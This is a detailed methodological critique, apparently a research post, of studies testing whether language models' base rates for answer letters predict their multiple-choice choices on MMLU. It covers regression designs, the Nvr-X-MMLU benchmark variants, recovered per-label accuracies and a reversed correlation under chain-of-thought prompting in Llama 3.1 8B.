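This mistake is an example of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment by the psychologist Edmund Coleman, which Herbert Clark made well known in 1973. One researcher believes that people handle nouns better than verbs, and another believes the opposite. Each picks fixed lists of nouns and verbs and tests many people on them. Both can get a significant result even if nouns and verbs are equally easy, because each result applies only to the words tested. The researchers treated those words as fixed, although their claims were about all nouns and verbs.

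Ball and colleagues found that the choice of prompt can be as misleading as the choice of word list. They asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 15 words, using 500 lists for each wording. GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% of the time when the list came first. The usual 95% margin of error for the first figure is about four points, but it covers only the random choice of lists. Ball and colleagues point out that this margin is a lower bound on the uncertainty of any claim about whether GPT-4 can count.

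The claim that cloze base rates predict counterfactual choices is about answer labels, cloze prompts and counterfactual prompts in general, but the data cover only the labels A to D and may cover only one template of each prompt type and one canary token. If the claim is also about language models in general, the data may cover only one model or five. Each of these is a sample from a larger population, and testing more questions with the same letters, templates and models doesn't make that sample larger.

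### Predicting each choice

A regression on individual questions makes better use of the data than a correlation over labels, and it can separate the effect of the base rates from that of knowledge. Let y_ia be 1 if a is the correct label for question i and 0 otherwise. A multinomial regression, which predicts one choice among several, can then take the form

P(choice on question i is a) ∝ exp[β ln B(a) + γ y_ia],

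where B(a) is the rescaled cloze base rate and the four probabilities sum to one. The coefficient γ measures how strongly the correct answer attracts the model. The coefficient β measures how strongly the base rates carry over to the target format, meaning the prompt format whose choices the researcher wants to forecast. If β is 1, they carry over at full strength. If it is 0, they have no effect, and if it is negative, the model tends to avoid the letters with high base rates. A single coefficient therefore gives both the direction and the size of the effect, where r² gives neither.

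The logarithm comes from the assumption that base rates and content multiply. Zheng and colleagues also assume this when they split a model's probability for a letter into a prior for the letter and a belief about the option's content. Their published figures for LLaMA-30B allow a rough check of this multiplicative model against the mixture model. Both can reproduce LLaMA-30B's four accuracies, measured with the correct answers moved to A, to B, to C and to D. Each then predicts how often LLaMA-30B should choose each letter on a balanced set of questions. Zheng and colleagues measured those shares separately, on 1,000 questions.

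| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model (k = 0.38) | 39.8% | 25.7% | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Multiplying model (content multiplies the correct letter's weight by 3.6) | 35.2% | 24.9% | 22.4% | 17.4% |
| Observed | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |

The mixture model puts about 5% of the choices on the wrong letter, and the multiplying model about 2%. This result comes from one language model on one benchmark, but it makes sense that the mixture model fits worse. It assumes that a language model either knows the answer or doesn't, and language models often have some idea of the answer without being sure.

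A researcher who doesn't trust either model can fit the regression to the wrong answers alone. Both models imply that when A is correct and the language model answers wrongly, it chooses B, C and D in proportion to those letters' guessing weights. Its knowledge cancels out of these proportions, so the regression doesn't need to estimate it.

However, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* that models choose some wrong options more often than others, and that this pattern changes with a model's ability. They studied the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. In one science question, for example, "Saturn" was a plausible mistake for a model with partial knowledge. Shuffling the option texts keeps such an option from always appearing under the same letter.

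Fei and colleagues also relax the assumption that γ is the same for every question. In their statistical model, each language model has one set of preferences for displayed positions that always applies and another that takes over as questions become too hard for it. The letters stay in their usual places, so these preferences combine the effects of position and label. This fits the idea that base rates should matter most on hard questions. The statistical model correctly predicted whether a held-out answer was right in 84.0% of cases, against 82.3% for the best conventional alternative. But Fei and colleagues learned the preferences from the answers themselves, not from empty prompts. To test cloze base rates, a researcher could replace the learned preferences with measured base rates and see how much of the improvement remains.

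The regression still relies on only four distinct base rates, one per letter, but software will treat the 14,042 questions as 14,042 pieces of evidence about β. *Using Multilevel Mediation Model to Measure the Contribution of Beliefs* describes the same problem in memory research, where copying a participant's one general prediction onto every trial makes the standard error too small. A small p-value for β shows that choices are related, positively or negatively, to those four base rates. Testing whether base rates forecast choices in general requires more label sets and more models.

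### Scoring the forecast on new questions

A forecast should be tested on questions that were not used to fit it. The researcher divides the questions into two groups, fits the coefficients on one, and scores the forecast on the other by the average of −ln P(actual choice). Lower scores are better, and a forecast that gives each of four letters 25% always scores ln 4, or 1.386.

Two comparisons give the score a meaning. The uniform forecast treats all letters alike, so it shows what knowing the correct answer achieves without any information about letters. The target-format forecast replaces the base rates with letter preferences estimated from the model's choices in the target format, so it shows how much there was to gain. All three need the same correct-answer term, or the comparison will mostly reward knowledge of the answer key. The useful number is the fraction of the possible improvement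 that the base rates achieve:

R = (uniform score − base-rate score) / (uniform score − target-format score).

The invented example with two templates shows why this test is stricter than a correlation. The table below uses the bracket template's base rates and the simplifying assumption that the model's choices were unrelated to which answers were correct.

| Forecast | A | B | C | D | Score | R |
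|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Base rates at full strength (β = 1) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.435 | −4.6 |
| Base rates with fitted strength (β = 0.28) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.376 | 0.97 |
| Shares in the target format | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.376 | 1 |

The base rates correlate with the choices at 0.99, but unadjusted, they exaggerate the model's bias so much that assuming no bias gives a better forecast. Setting β to 0.28 makes their forecasts very accurate. But the researcher must either estimate that value from choices in the target format or assume that the value found for other models applies.

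If she has to collect such choices anyway, she may not need the base rates. Estimating three free letter shares from n questions adds about 3/(2n) to the expected score. In this example, letter shares estimated from roughly 150 target-format questions would already beat the uniform forecast. Zheng and colleagues correct for label bias in a similar way, estimating a model's prior from about 5% of the test questions with the options rearranged. A cloze forecast is worth having if it beats a target-format sample that takes the same compute. For counterfactual prompts that sample is tiny, because 24 prompts cover only six questions.

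If the researcher asks each question in several orders or wordings, her estimate of the uncertainty of R also has to account for the similarity between answers to the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors on popular benchmarks can be more than three times larger after allowing for related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, which also works here. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the versions of each one together, recomputes R, and repeats this a few thousand times.

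### More letters, templates and models

A correlation is much more informative when a question has ten options. By Student's formula, the mean r² for ten unrelated points is 1/9, compared with 1/3 for four, and a correlation of 0.63 is enough for significance at the 5% level. There are more than 3.6 million ways to reassign ten base rates among the options. Fei and colleagues' collection includes questions with up to ten options.

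If base rates fall steadily from A to J and the model also prefers options near the top of the list, the base rates will correlate strongly with the model's choices even if the letters themselves have no effect. The test therefore has to vary the position of each letter. There are too many possible orders to run them all, but ten rotations of the list put each letter in each position once.

Other label sets test whether the forecast follows the labels. A researcher can measure base rates for 1 to 4, for a to d, or for four letters from the middle of the alphabet, and check whether the model's choices shift accordingly. Zheng and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU suggest that label bias varies with the label set. The standard deviation of the model's label-split accuracies was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 3.8 with numbers and 8.1 with letters in brackets. If base rates explain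 label bias, they should be most uneven for letters in brackets and least uneven for numbers. Ten label sets would also provide ten correlations based on different base rates, and these would be much closer to independent tests than correlations from 57 subjects.

Using several templates guards against a result that depends on one wording, and adding worked examples counts as a change of wording. LLaMA-30B avoided option C when Zheng and colleagues gave it no examples and favoured C when they gave it five. A base rate measured without examples would have predicted the wrong bias for at least one of those prompts.

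A claim about language models in general needs to be tested on many models, with each model counted as one observation. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, common methods for clustered data have false positive rates of 8% to 12% instead of the nominal 5%, and it gives about 50 as the usual minimum. An exact sign test avoids this excess of false positives with fewer models. If β were equally likely to be positive or negative in each model, at least 10 of 12 models would agree on its sign only about 4% of the time.

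The test also needs models whose base rates differ. In Moore and colleagues' June paper, A had the highest base rate in all five models. If all five also overuse A on real questions, perhaps because A comes first, the match could be a coincidence, and finding it in five models is no stronger evidence than finding it in one. To check for this, the researcher can forecast each model's choices with its own base rates and then with those of every other model. If the borrowed base rates predict the choices just as well, they reflect a preference the models share, and measuring each model separately adds nothing to the forecast.

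### A decision rule

A researcher who chooses the outcome, scale and template after seeing the results can nearly always find a correlation to report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows an earlier method with two useful safeguards. One is a null test on two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. The other is a set of equivalence bounds, fixed in advance, that define how small an effect must be to count as no effect.

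A comparable rule for base rates might use 12 models with varied base rates. Before running any real questions, the researcher writes down the templates, the target format, how the questions are divided, and the thresholds. The thresholds below are examples, and others might also be reasonable.

1. Check that there is a bias to forecast. Estimate the letter preferences from half of the target-format choices and score them on the other half. If they don't beat the uniform forecast, stop, because the test can't show anything about the base rates.
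2. Check the measurement on an easy case. The base rates should forecast choices on cloze prompts, where the format is nearly the same. If they don't, a failure on another format might only mean that the template was poor.
3. Accept that base rates rank the labels if β is positive in at least 10 of the 12 models and each model's own base rates forecast better, on average, than borrowed ones. If β is negative in at least 10, report a reversal.
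4. Accept that base rates give the size of the bias if R is at least 0.5 on new questions and its 95% interval stays above zero. The value of β must come from somewhere other than the target-format choices, for example from cloze prompts or from other models.
5. Conclude that base rates don't carry over only if the 95% interval for the average β lies between −0.1 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, a letter with four times the base rate of another gets only 15% more of the guesses. Check the individual models as well, because strong positive and negative effects could cancel in the average.
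6. Call any other result undecided.

Comparing two formats requires one more test. Suppose β is clearly positive for cloze prompts, while its interval for counterfactual prompts includes zero. The two values may not differ significantly, so these results alone don't justify concluding that counterfactual prompts weaken the effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this inference as an error and recommends comparing the two effects directly. The researcher can subtract one β from the other within each model and test whether the differences tend to have the same sign.

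## Five models compared on cloze and counterfactual prompts

In August 2024, Moore and colleagues wrote that cloze base rates predict counterfactual choices, citing their own study from that June as evidence. The study, published in the Findings of EMNLP that November, covers five models: OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Upstage's Solar 10.7B. They ran all five zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt. They lacked the computing resources for larger models and for the five worked examples that developers often include when they report MMLU scores.

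The study has four hypotheses:

1. The base rates of the answer labels are uneven.
2. Uneven base rates influence the choices on cloze prompts.
3. Counterfactual prompting mitigates this influence.
4. A variation of the benchmark can separate the influence of base rates from knowledge.

Moore and colleagues accepted all but the third. For each model and MMLU subject, they correlated base rates from their bracket template with label-split accuracy, so each correlation has only four data points.

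### The correlations

The answer label A had the highest cloze base rate in all five models. On cloze prompts, GPT-2 answered A to nearly everything, so its accuracy was almost perfect when A was correct and almost zero otherwise. Mistral and Solar had a weaker bias toward A. In these three models, the base rates correlated almost perfectly with accuracy split by correct label across all subjects. Moore and colleagues describe both the differences in accuracy and the correlations as insignificant for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

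Knowledge alone doesn't explain why the Llama models differ from the others. Llama 3 was the most accurate model on cloze prompts, at 57.4%, but Solar reached 56.4% and its accuracies still correlated with its base rates. Llama 2 got only 34.8% right, so base rates could have influenced many of its guesses, but its correlation wasn't significant either.

On counterfactual prompts, the correlation was much weaker in every model except Llama 3, where it was already weak on cloze prompts. In Mistral, it fell from nearly perfect to none. Moore and colleagues had expected counterfactual prompts to remove the effect, but they conclude that the prompts can reduce it in some models without eliminating it.

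In the abstract, however, Moore and colleagues write that counterfactual prompting "does sufficiently mitigate the BRP effect", and the sentence is still in the published version. The most likely explanation is a missing "not", because the body of the paper explicitly rejects the hypothesis, under a heading to the effect that counterfactual prompting does not eliminate the effect.

"Mitigate" is also an ambiguous word for this result. A weaker correlation means that the model's biases line up less closely with its base rates, but the biases may be as large as before. A model that switched from always choosing A to always choosing C would be just as biased, even though its choices would no longer correlate with an A-heavy base rate. This also matters for several earlier studies that Moore and colleagues list as using counterfactual prompts, on subjects such as concept formation and strategic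 decisions.

### Which base rates did the counterfactual correlations use?

Moore and colleagues could use either cloze base rates or counterfactual ones, which come from an adapted version of the empty prompt. Only a correlation between *cloze* base rates and counterfactual choices would test whether cloze base rates predict choices in another format, because counterfactual base rates come from the same format as the choices.

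The June paper doesn't specify which set of base rates went into the counterfactual correlations. Some of its wording points to cloze base rates. They are the only ones the results section describes, and the main figure's caption refers only to "the answer BRP". Moore and colleagues also attribute the effect that remained under counterfactual prompts to a base rate "coming from the answer choice", which sounds like the probability of the letter itself.

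The August paper suggests the opposite. In it, Moore and colleagues describe replicating the June findings "by computing the BRP using CF prompts". They find weak correlations and call this consistent with the earlier work. They also list the "lack of correlation between CF overt behavior and CF BRPs" among the results that future theory should explain. One sentence in the replication passage calls the base rates "cloze BRP", but this is almost certainly a mistake, since the same paper has just reported strong correlations for cloze base rates. However, Moore and colleagues also say in the August paper that the June study found cloze base rates predictive in both formats, so their account of the June study is inconsistent.

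Moore and colleagues seem more likely to have used counterfactual base rates than cloze base rates. If so, the June study didn't test whether cloze base rates predict counterfactual choices. If they used cloze base rates, it did test this, and the predictions were mostly poor, with much weaker correlations in four of the five models. Either way, the August claim lacks support. Researchers who want to build on the result should check the released code and the data archive listed in the published version before citing it.

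### Nvr-X-MMLU

The study also introduces a set of modified benchmarks called Nvr-X-MMLU, where "Nvr-X" is short for "never X". In Nvr-A the correct answer is never at A, in Nvr-B it is never at B, and so on. A program makes Nvr-A by shuffling each question's option texts, and reshuffling whenever the correct one lands on A, so the correct answer ends up at B, C and D equally often. The labels stay in alphabetical order. A model's Nvr-X-MMLU score is its lowest accuracy on the four sets.

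The design reveals strategies that are hard to tell apart on ordinary MMLU. The MMLU column below shows the average shares of correct answers that Moore and colleagues report.

| Strategy | Nvr-A | Each other set | Nvr-X-MMLU score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always choose A | 0% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Never choose A, otherwise choose at random | 33% | 22% | 22% | 26% |

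The 22% is two-thirds times one-third. In Nvr-B, for instance, A is the correct answer to a third of the questions, and the model gets all of those wrong. On the other two-thirds, it picks the correct label from the remaining three a third of the time.

These are the accuracies that Moore and colleagues report, in percent:

| Model and prompt | Nvr-A | Nvr-B | Nvr-C | Nvr-D | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
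| GPT-2, cloze | 0.7 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2, cloze | 31.4 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 41.7 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3, cloze | 56.0 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| Mistral, cloze | 27.3 | 44.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 39.3 |
| Solar, cloze | 50.3 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| GPT-2, counterfactual | 13.4 | 32.6 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 24.8 |
| Llama 2, counterfactual | 23.8 | 27.0 | 20.1 | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3, counterfactual | 34.1 | 40.2 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 34.1 |
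| Mistral, counterfactual | 10.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 34.1 | 33.8 |
| Solar, counterfactual | 11.3 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 36.6 |

With cloze prompts, GPT-2 almost perfectly matches the strategy of always choosing A. All five models do worst on Nvr-A, where A is never the correct answer. With counterfactual prompts, only Llama 3 stays above 25% on all four sets. Moore and colleagues take the drop from cloze to counterfactual accuracy as a sign that the models' understanding is brittle. It could equally mean that comparing the probability of "best" four times is a poor way to measure what a small model knows.

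Moore and colleagues intend the score to measure understanding independently of test-taking strategy, but it doesn't fully succeed, because it penalises biased guessing without removing the benefit of unbiased guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 40% of the questions without guessing. One chooses A for the rest and scores 40% on Nvr-A. The other chooses at random for the rest and scores 55% on every set, because a quarter of its guesses are right.

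### Recovering the accuracy for each label

The table holds more information about label bias than the score does. Let a_A be a model's accuracy when the correct answer is at A, and likewise for the other labels. In Nvr-A a third of the correct answers are at B, a third at C and a third at D, so

N_A = (a_B + a_C + a_D) / 3,

where N_A is the accuracy on Nvr-A. Each label's accuracy enters three of the four sets, so the four set accuracies add up to the same total S as the four label accuracies. It follows that

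a_A = S − 3N_A,

and the same holds for B, C and D.

For Mistral with counterfactual prompts, S is 106.9 points. Subtracting three times 10.7 gives an accuracy of 74.8% when A is correct. The method requires a model's accuracy when B is correct to be the same in Nvr-A, Nvr-C and Nvr-D. It should be, apart from chance variation, because in all three sets the other three texts are in random order once the correct text is at B.

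The table below gives the results in percent, calculated from the published figures. Moore and colleagues do not report these results themselves. With about 14,000 questions per set, each result has a standard error of roughly one percentage point, which is enough to explain the impossible −1 for GPT-2. The "implied MMLU" column weights the four accuracies by the average shares of correct answers in MMLU.

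| Model and prompt | A | B | C | D | Implied MMLU | Reported MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, cloze | 98 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 23.2 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2, cloze | 53 | 28 | 44 | 22 | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3, cloze | 67 | 59 | 63 | 46 | 58.3 | 57.4 |
| Mistral, cloze | 88 | 36 | 29 | 16 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| Solar, cloze | 82 | 46 | 51 | 55 | 57.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-2, counterfactual | 61 | 3 | 5 | 33 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
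| Llama 2, counterfactual | 30 | 21 | 41 | 9 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3, counterfactual | 48 | 30 | 57 | 16 | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| Mistral, counterfactual | 75 | 12 | 16 | 5 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Solar, counterfactual | 80 | 12 | 18 | 5 | 27.0 | 36.6 |

These accuracies are better evidence in one respect than the ones in the paper's correlations. Shuffling spreads easy and hard questions evenly over the labels, so difficulty can't explain the differences in accuracy between labels. But A still always comes first, so the effects of letter and position can't be separated.

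The recovered figures also show that the original table understates label bias, because a gap between two labels shrinks to a third of its size when it appears as a gap between two sets. Moore and colleagues describe Llama 2, Llama 3 and Solar as slightly preferring A on cloze prompts but largely consistent across the sets. Llama 2's accuracies range only from 31% to 42% across the four sets, but they range from 22% to 53% across the four labels, which is a considerable spread.

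### How far a preference for A predicts the choices

A has the highest cloze base rate in all five models, so the simplest forecast is that each model will do best when A is correct. All five do so on cloze prompts. On counterfactual prompts, GPT-2, Mistral and Solar still do best when A is correct, but both Llama models do best when C is correct.

Three correct forecasts out of five are weak evidence. If each model's top label were drawn at random from the four labels, at least three forecasts would be correct about 10% of the time. Because the forecast is A for every model, the results also can't show that measuring each model separately helped.

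Three further quantities help to interpret the recovered accuracies.

- The A-only correlation is the correlation between the recovered accuracies and an artificial set of base rates that is high for A and equal for B, C and D. It shows how much of a correlation could come from the top letter alone.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the four accuracies in percentage points, which is the measure of label bias that Zheng and colleagues use.
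- The content share is (S − 1)/3, with the accuracies as fractions. A model that ignores the question and picks labels in fixed proportions has accuracies that add up to 1, whatever those proportions are. A model that is always right has accuracies that add up to 4. The content share is therefore 0 for pure label bias and 1 for perfect knowledge.

| Model | A-only correlation, cloze | A-only correlation, counterfactual | Spread, cloze | Spread, counterfactual | Content share, cloze | Content share, counterfactual |
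|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 42 | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 12 | 12 | 16% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 8 | 16 | 45% | 17% |
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.99 | 27 | 28 | 23% | 2% |
| Solar | 0.97 | 0.99 | 14 | 30 | 44% | 5% |

The cloze column reproduces the pattern Moore and colleagues found, with nearly perfect correlations in GPT-2, Mistral and Solar and lower ones in the Llama models. However, the column uses no measured base rates. Knowing that A comes first is enough to reproduce the pattern, so the near-perfect correlations give little evidence that the base rates of B, C and D predict anything. In Solar, for example, the accuracies for B, C and D lie within nine points of each other, and the 27-point gap between A and the next label produces almost the whole correlation.

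The spread fell only for GPT-2. It roughly doubled for Llama 3 and Solar and hardly changed for the other two models, so these results don't support the idea that counterfactual prompts reduce label bias.

The counterfactual prompts did reduce the influence of the question. Mistral's content share fell from 23% to 2% and Llama 2's from 16% to 1%. At that level, it makes almost no difference which option is correct, so each label's accuracy is practically its share of all choices. Base rates should predict choices best under these conditions. GPT-2 chose A about 60% of the time, as its base rate predicted, but Llama 2 chose C about 41% of the time and A about 30%, although its cloze base rate strongly favoured A. Llama 2 is probably the clearest counterexample in the study, because the failed prediction can't be explained by the model knowing too many of the answers.

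### Two models whose scores do not add up

Mistral and Solar have A-only correlations of 0.99 on counterfactual prompts. This looks like the best evidence for the forecast on those prompts, but these are also the two models whose published scores are inconsistent.

A model's MMLU accuracy must equal the average of its accuracies for the four labels, weighted by how often each label is correct. On cloze prompts, the score implied by the recovered label accuracies is within two percentage points of the reported score for every model. On counterfactual prompts, it is within one point for GPT-2 and Llama 2, but three points too high for Llama 3, more than eight points too low for Mistral and almost ten points too low for Solar. The reported scores have standard errors of about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain gaps that large. Mistral's recovered accuracies would produce its reported 33.8%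 only if A were the correct answer to about 36% of MMLU questions, and the actual figure is about 23%.

Shuffling changes the questions slightly by breaking options such as "both A and B" and putting numerical options out of order. But the cloze runs presumably used the same kind of shuffled questions, and their scores barely moved. Another difference between the ordinary and shuffled counterfactual runs, or a mistake in the table, seems more plausible. One possible difference is the wording of the prompt. It ends with "answer X is the" in one version of the paper and "answer choice A is the" in another, but nothing in the paper shows that the wording changed between runs.

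The inconsistency also means that Mistral's results can't show which base rates Moore and colleagues used. They report no correlation for Mistral on counterfactual prompts. If they had correlated an A-heavy cloze base rate with accuracies like the recovered ones, they would have found a nearly perfect correlation. So either they used counterfactual base rates, or Mistral didn't lean towards A on the ordinary questions. The mismatch in its scores makes the second explanation a real possibility.

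Without Mistral and Solar, predicting A on counterfactual prompts is correct for one of the three remaining models, GPT-2. I would not count Mistral and Solar as successes until someone has rerun them.

### Age of the models and the lack of a replication

No published study appears to have replicated this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The August 2024 follow-up by Moore and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B. The other follow-up, a proposal by co-author Pham (2025) in *Truth Behind the Scene*, contains no results.

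Pham suggests two adversarial prompts that build on the June study. The first, a counterfactual prompt, tells the model to rely on surface patterns and to assume that the longest, most detailed answer is usually correct. The second gives the model an example of faulty reasoning, in which A > B and B > C lead to A = C, before asking it to reason about the question. Pham expects models that depend on test-taking strategies to do badly on the first prompt, but a model that follows instructions well could also do badly on it. Neither prompt includes a measurement of base rates, so running them would not show whether cloze base rates predict what a model chooses under other prompt formats.

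The five models date from 2019 to early 2024, and Moore and colleagues caution that the effects may not persist in larger models or when the prompt includes worked examples. Strong models get most of MMLU right, which leaves few answers that a base rate could change, so a replication should also include harder questions.

A rerun on current open-weight models wouldn't need much computing. The June experiments took about 45 hours on one A100 for all five models, both prompt formats and all the benchmark variants. The rerun should measure both kinds of base rate and compare each with the models' choices in both formats. It should also save each model's choice on every question, so that nobody has to reconstruct the label accuracies from a table of averages.

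## Llama 3.1: a reversed correlation, and reasoning before the answer

In their second study, from August 2024, Moore and colleagues measured cloze and counterfactual base rates in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with the model's choices on MMLU. They recorded those choices only on counterfactual prompts, with and without reasoning. They expected reasoning to remove the influence of the base rates. Instead, the correlation between cloze base rates and choices became stronger, and it was negative.

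The expectation came from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, heuristic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Moore and colleagues argued that a model that has to answer immediately defaults to a letter or position it tends to choose, and that reasoning first would make this unnecessary.

The study's figures in this section all come from the August 2024 version. The abstract of the 2025 revision, *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast*, gives no figures and doesn't mention that the correlation is negative. It also omits the phrase "confirmation bias", which the August abstract used for the effect of reasoning.

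### The three ways of asking

Every prompt shows the question and its options, labelled "choice A" to "choice D", and ends with a query about whether the model believes a particular choice is most correct. The researchers measure the probability of "Yes". The three arms of the study differ in what comes between the options and the query.

1. In the counterfactual arm there is no reasoning. The researchers query the four options separately and record the one with the highest probability of "Yes".
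2. In the counterfactual arm with chain of thought, the prompt adds "Let's think step by step" and the model writes up to 100 tokens. The researchers then query all four options after the same text. They do this with ten texts per question and average each option's ten probabilities.
3. In the third arm, Agnostically Primed Chain of Thought (APriCoT), the prompt says "Let's evaluate choice A step by step". The model writes ten texts about A, and after each one the researchers query only A. They do the same for B, C and D, and record the option with the highest average.

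APriCoT therefore needs 40 texts per question, or 561,680 for the whole benchmark, which is four times as many as ordinary chain of thought.

A hundred tokens is about 75 English words, so many of the texts probably stop in the middle of an argument before the prompt continues with "In conclusion" and the query. Averaging raw probabilities gives more weight to texts after which "Yes" is likely for every option. For example, "Yes" might have a probability of 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B after one text, and 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B after each of the other nine. A would then have the higher average, 0.108 against 0.107, although "Yes" was more likely for B after nine of the ten texts.

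The paper doesn't specify whether the model was the base or instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. A replication should run both, since Bhatt and Ivanova found that estimates of label bias from content-free prompts were far less accurate for the base version.

There is also no cloze arm, so the study can't show whether its base rates predict choices even on ordinary cloze prompts.

### Mostly C, and never D

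The cloze base rates ranked the labels A, D, B, C. Without reasoning, the model strongly preferred C and strongly avoided D, while A and B each got roughly their fair share. With chain of thought, it chose C almost exclusively, rarely chose A, and never chose D. APriCoT produced a nearly even spread of choices that closely matched the distribution of correct answers.

| Arm | r² with cloze base rates | r² with counterfactual base rates | Accuracy |
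|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.68 | 0.11 | 37.96% |
| Counterfactual with chain of thought | 0.93 | 0.0008 | 35.56% |
| APriCoT | 0.35 | 0.12 | 42.79% |
| Correct answers | 0.08 | not reported | |

Given the model's accuracy with chain of thought, "almost exclusively" can mean that it chose C for at most about 90% of questions. C is the correct answer to about a quarter of MMLU questions, so a model that always chose C would score about 25%. The other ten percentage points must come from correct choices of A and B, so the model chose those letters at least 10% of the time. It could have chosen C as often as 90% of the time only if every choice of A or B was correct, so the content of the questions probably had a lot to do with when it chose A or B instead.

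Moore and colleagues write that they measured the choices "across all choice orderings", but the templates and algorithms they print don't reorder the options. If the options kept their usual order, the preference for C could equally be a preference for whichever option comes third.

Earlier Llama models also preferred C. In the June study by Moore and colleagues, the accuracies recovered from the modified benchmarks show that Llama 2 and Llama 3 both did best on counterfactual prompts when C was correct and worst when D was. That study used "best" as the canary instead of "Yes" and worded the prompt differently. An older Llama's choices on counterfactual prompts would therefore have predicted Llama 3.1's preferred letter better than Llama 3.1's own cloze base rates did.

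### What a reversed sign does to a forecast

Moore and colleagues describe the strong correlations under chain of thought as negative. The correlation without chain of thought must also be negative, because the model chose C most often and D least often, while C had the lowest base rate and D the second highest. Taking square roots gives correlations of about −0.82 without chain of thought and −0.96 with it. The text doesn't give the sign of the correlation for APriCoT.

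An example with invented numbers can show whether an r² of 0.68 makes for a useful forecast. Suppose the base rates for A to D were 0.29, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.28, and the model chose those letters 25%, 25%, 40% and 10% of the time. These numbers fit the published description of the counterfactual arm and give an r² of 0.67. The table scores several forecasts of the letter shares, ignoring which answers are correct. Lower scores are better, and R is the fraction of the possible improvement over a uniform forecast that a forecast achieves.

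| Forecast | A | B | C | D | Score | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Base rates at full strength (β = 1) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 1.482 | −1.0 |
| Base rates reversed (β = −1.43) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.331 | 0.58 |
| Shares in the target format | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.290 | 1 |

A researcher who relied on the base rates would do worse than one who assumed no bias. Using them to correct the model's scores would shift choices from A and D to C, which the model already chooses too often.

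With the sign reversed, the same base rates give a reasonable forecast, though they still miss the model's tendency to avoid D, because D's base rate is almost the same as A's. But she would have to know beforehand that the sign needs reversing. The relationship isn't negative in every model, since GPT-2 had its highest cloze base rate at A and also favoured A on counterfactual prompts. Neither study offers a way to tell which sign a new model will have. To find out, she would have to run some counterfactual prompts on real questions, which would measure the letter preferences directly.

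### How much an r² of 0.93 proves

As an illustration, the rule for a single correlation over four labels (p = 1 − |r|) would give p = 0.18 for an r² of 0.68 and p = 0.04 for an r² of 0.93. The paper reports six such correlations between base rates and choices, three for each kind of base rate. If all six were independent and none reflected a real relationship, at least one would have an r² of 0.93 or higher about 20% of the time.

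Averaging over 57 subjects adds little to this evidence, because a model that almost always chooses C has nearly the same distribution of choices in every subject, and therefore nearly the same correlation.

That correlation measures how far C's base rate is from the others. If the model always chose C and the base rates fell in equal steps in the order A, D, B, C, r² would be 0.60. If it always chose C and the other three letters had equal base rates, with C's lower, r² would be exactly 1. With those same base rates, a model that always chose some other letter would have an r² of only 0.11.

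The near-perfect correlation therefore mainly reflects the fact that the letter the model chose most often also had the lowest base rate. This would happen one time in four if the two rankings were unrelated. The order of the other letters adds little, because an exact reversal of the base rates would make A the least chosen letter, and D was chosen less often than A.

The ranking of the base rates may be unreliable because the probabilities under the August template are tiny. If the letters rank differently when measured with a leading space, the correlation may not be reversed.

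### Did the reasoning confirm an early choice?

Moore and colleagues suggest that the model settles on an answer early and that its reasoning then reinforces the choice, much as confirmation bias does in people. They cite earlier work in which models rationalised answers induced early in the reasoning. The overall pattern gives this some support, because the model preferred C without reasoning and much more strongly with it.

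The explanation fits individual questions less well. Without reasoning, the model chose A on roughly a quarter of the questions. With reasoning, it hardly ever chose A, so reasoning replaced most of those initial choices instead of confirming them. It also replaced any initial choice of D.

The term is also awkward because the correlation is negative. If the base rates represent the probability the model gives each letter before it sees a question, the model then chose the least probable letter. Moore and colleagues call this "anti-confirmation bias" and say they have no mechanistic explanation for it.

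A simpler explanation is that the short reasoning texts made the content of the options matter less. Suppose "Yes" is always slightly more likely after a query about C. This small bonus rarely changes the result if the correct option usually has a large advantage over the others, but it changes many more results if a truncated text about the question brings the four options closer together. Accuracy should then fall, and it did, by 2.4 percentage points.

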